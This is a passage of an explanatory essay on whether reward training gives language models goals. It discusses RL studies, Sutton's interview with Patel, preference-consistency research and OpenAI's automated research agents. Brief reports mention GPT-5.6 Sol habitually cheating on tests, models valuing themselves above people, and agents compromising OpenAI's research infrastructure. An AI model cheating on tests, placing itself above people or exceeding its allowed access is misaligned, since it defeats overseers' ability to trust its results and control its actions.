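Zhang and colleagues studied which parts of a solution account for the improvement. They had the smaller pretrained Qwen model write solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two differed, which happened about 4% of the time. They also tried simpler changes, such as making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did.

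| Version | AIME problems solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Made to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Given the trained model's choice where the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed choices recovered about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the opening word alone recovered 35%. In one solution, the pretrained model had just added two numbers when the trained model's choice, "Wait", replaced its own. The pretrained model then checked whether it had counted anything twice. The fixed rule made the results worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that didn't need checking.

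This is some evidence for Byrnes's view that reward selects thoughts. The pretrained model could already check a sum, but the trained one had apparently learned from reward when to do so. However, when Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody knows how many of those mattered.

The borrowed choices also had a larger effect than the figure of 4% suggests. Each became part of the text that the pretrained model continued from, and the solutions were almost twice as long, averaging 6,217 tokens compared with 3,248.

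With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4% and the pretrained one 61.6%. So the trained model's choices helped even with some problems it failed to solve alone. The combination's lead over the pretrained model was small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a trained model's own pass@k measures everything the model learned from reward.

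### Learning to finish a task

A mathematics problem usually requires one long answer. A model may learn more from reward on tasks where it acts, sees the result, and has to decide what to do next.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with questions that required searching through short texts. The hardest kind took at least two searches, because the first result determined what to look for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first had to identify the director. Zhai and colleagues took a model that could already follow instructions and trained one copy with reward and another by imitation, using the same 200 practice problems. Each version then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of the hardest kind.

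| Version | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 77 |
| Trained by imitation | 73 |
| Trained with reward | 81 |

The version trained with reward solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed on one that the original did solve. If the training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with imitation, where nine questions were solved only by the version trained with reward and one only by the imitator. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

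Zhai and colleagues conclude that the model learned new abilities from reward because it could explore for itself. But the researchers built the examples for imitation from notes supplied with the questions, and the model might have learned more from better examples. A survey from the same month, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the original models' limits as "largely unbreached" by reward. It attributes this partly to the huge number of possible actions and the scarcity of rewards.

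By November 2026, researchers had a better idea of what reward adds to such a model. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reward could complete tasks that the original model failed even with many attempts. They then put both versions in the same situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. The two tasks were programming and a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

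| Measure | Programming | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained version chose a better action | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, immediately after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Original version's success rate after a mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained version's success rate after a mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In most situations, the trained version's next action was no better than the original's, and on average it was slightly worse. Its advantage came from recovering after mistakes and from the later stages of a task. When Zhu and colleagues limited the number of steps, the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

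A system that recovers from its mistakes has more of a goal than one that chooses well only when nothing has gone wrong. Imitation may teach recovery badly, because expert examples seldom include the learner's own mistakes. So reward may contribute less to what a model knows than to its ability to keep working toward a result.

### Sutton's objection

Sutton doubts that language models are the right starting point. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence." When Patel suggests that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replies that this isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world.

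Sutton is right about pretraining, since the model's predictions don't change the text. But a finished system can have a goal that was not part of its training objective. For example, a model trained to predict the text of detective stories might, when connected to a search engine, look for evidence until it had identified a culprit. Patel also points out that models have achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, apparently with the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepts that such a model can be given the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks this is different from dealing with the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

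Sutton also argues that a language model in use never finds out whether it said the right thing. It has no goal that would make one reply better than another, and it doesn't change in response to what happens next. Patel answers that a model will predict a user's reply if asked to, and that it may notice halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton doesn't think this is enough, because a system that is really surprised should adjust what it expects in future.

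This part of the objection is more about learning than motivation. AlphaZero with fixed settings still plays to win, even though it doesn't learn from its opponent's moves. A language model could be one part of a system that keeps learning, as a commenter suggests in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*. For example, an AI office assistant could write down what each client prefers and read its notes before the next meeting. Sutton would want the learning to change the network itself, because the world is too big for anyone to put everything a worker needs into the network in advance.

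On one point, Sutton is closer to his opponents than he sounds, because his view doesn't require reward to supply most of a system's understanding. It does require the system to learn from its own actions. He says that a system learns its model of the world by doing things and seeing what happens, and that the model is "not learned from reward." In his account, reward is a small but crucial part of what the system has to predict. He would also include increased understanding of the environment in the reward, which amounts to building in curiosity.

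Patel's best reply is that pretraining gives a system a sensible starting point, since it can then get some answers right and learn from them. The method that compares eight answers needs this kind of start. Sutton says that people who begin with human knowledge have, in practice, always become stuck with it and lost to those who relied on experience and computing power. AlphaZero is evidence for this, because it improved on AlphaGo without using human games. But AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton praise in their essay, evidently didn't get stuck. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more through its own practice, and won a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

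Patel and Sutton also disagree about how people learn. Patel argues that hunting seals in the Arctic involves so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton replies that imitation is a thin layer on top of trial and error, and that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Seal hunting is a good example of how imitation can pass on more than one person could discover, but an apprentice hunter also has to practice and learn from the results.

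### Can experience go beyond human knowledge?

Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience depends mainly on the limits of human knowledge, and less on whether language models have goals. A system that had learned only from the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from the thinking of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond those ideas by testing them. Similarly, an expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, whereas someone who eats it can report the result. A system rewarded according to the expert's guess can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates.

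This is a good argument that a system needs feedback from the world to make reliable discoveries, but not that it needs such feedback to be generally intelligent, since most intelligent people never discover a law of physics. Someone else could also carry out the tests. A language model might propose an experiment, which a chemist performs, and engineers then add the result to the model's training data.

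Silver and Sutton also do not require the system to choose its own final goals. In one design they describe, a user asks for help getting fit, and a network turns this request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step count. The system then adjusts the reward according to how satisfied the user is. Such a system might pursue the goal for years, but the user would still have chosen it.

Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company formed to build systems that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he now considers language models "roughly a quarter of intelligence". That estimate is more generous than his earlier remarks suggested, though it still leaves much of intelligence to come from experience.

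### Do language models have preferences of their own?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that models' preferences were highly consistent, even when the researchers sampled them independently, and that larger models were more consistent. This may be surprising, because a model that has learned from millions of writers might express different preferences in every conversation.

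A simple test of consistency is whether a model's preferences among three options run in a circle, as when it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. There are eight possible combinations of choices across the three pairs, and two are circular, so a model that chose at random would fail a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems "in a meaningful sense", and report cases in which a model valued itself above people.

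But a stated preference isn't necessarily a desire. A novelist can answer consistently for a character whose wishes she doesn't share, and a model may have learned to answer for a character called the assistant. According to *AI Wellbeing*, someone who thinks desires are dispositions must examine all of a system's behaviour to see whether it acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. If a model really prefers saving forests to saving money, as it says, it should order recycled paper even when it costs more.

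Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, including theories based on what information a state carries and what causes it. If they are right, a language model can represent a food pellet, which the table learner perhaps cannot. But representing a pellet doesn't imply wanting one, since a model can also represent an earthquake.

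Other researchers have tested how models behave when given a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose a model can look up flight prices and compare them, but when asked for the cheapest of ten flights, it checks three and stops. It would get a low score for goal-directedness because it had the necessary abilities but didn't fully use them. In tests of models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, most were not fully goal-directed. These models dated from early 2025 or before, and developers have since used language models much more for long tasks.

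*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines how well an agent keeps to its goal when its surroundings change. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach one goal in order to achieve another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour. The researchers tested the agent's abilities first, because an agent that often fails may simply lack skill. They also looked for information about the goal in its internal activity, which gives evidence that behaviour alone can't provide.

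So there is better evidence that models have consistent preferences and partly pursue the goals they are given than that they have goals of their own. On the strongest reading of "needs motivation", a system must have a goal that keeps directing it when nobody has set it a task. An ordinary chat model does no computing between requests. Engineers can connect it to software that keeps prompting it, but then the software is what keeps it going. In this respect, the model resembles the patients who could think well once someone had got them started.

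A model may still carry a tendency from one task to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol had a habit of cheating on tests, which affected how it carried out many requests even though none of them asked it to cheat. A tendency like this persists as a desire does, but it has no effect until someone gives the model a task.

### Long tasks with borrowed goals

If goals from other people are enough, a language model should be able to do demanding work for hours without any ambitions of its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's progress in automating its own research. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

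People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. By mid-August, agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in its research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure would also rise if an agent took ten hours to do a one-hour job.

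These results are fairly good evidence that borrowed goals can support long and difficult work. An agent fixing a training program needs to know what a working program would look like and keep going until it has one, but it doesn't have to care about the future of artificial intelligence. This fits the middle reading of "needs motivation", which is that a system needs a goal while it is working.

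The agents still needed people for more than the initial request. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher might step in because the agent had lost track of the goal, but also because it had made a technical mistake or the researcher had changed their mind. The figures are approximate because OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether the tasks succeeded and left out those with uncertain results. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting progress.

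OpenAI divides research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Researchers used agents more in every phase as the year went on, but high-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That fraction depends on which jobs people gave to agents, and researchers may have preferred to do the planning themselves. A plan also takes fewer words than the program that carries it out. The small fraction therefore doesn't show that agents without motivation can't decide what is worth doing.

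A system pursuing a goal that someone else gave it can still go beyond its instructions. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it can take harmful steps towards that goal. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to run training.

Longer projects would require agents to make more of the decisions that people now make. Patel asks how a system could learn to run a new company when the reward might take ten years to arrive. Sutton replies that a learned estimate of future reward can provide feedback along the way, as it does in chess. The company's owner could still set the final goal.

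A better test would give agents a year, a budget and one broad instruction, such as to reduce the electricity that language models use. They would have to choose their own projects, notice which were failing, and drop some without being told to. If they succeeded, they would have done so with a single goal that someone else gave them. If they drifted from one easy experiment to another, researchers would still have to find out whether the agents lacked motivation or just good judgement about research.
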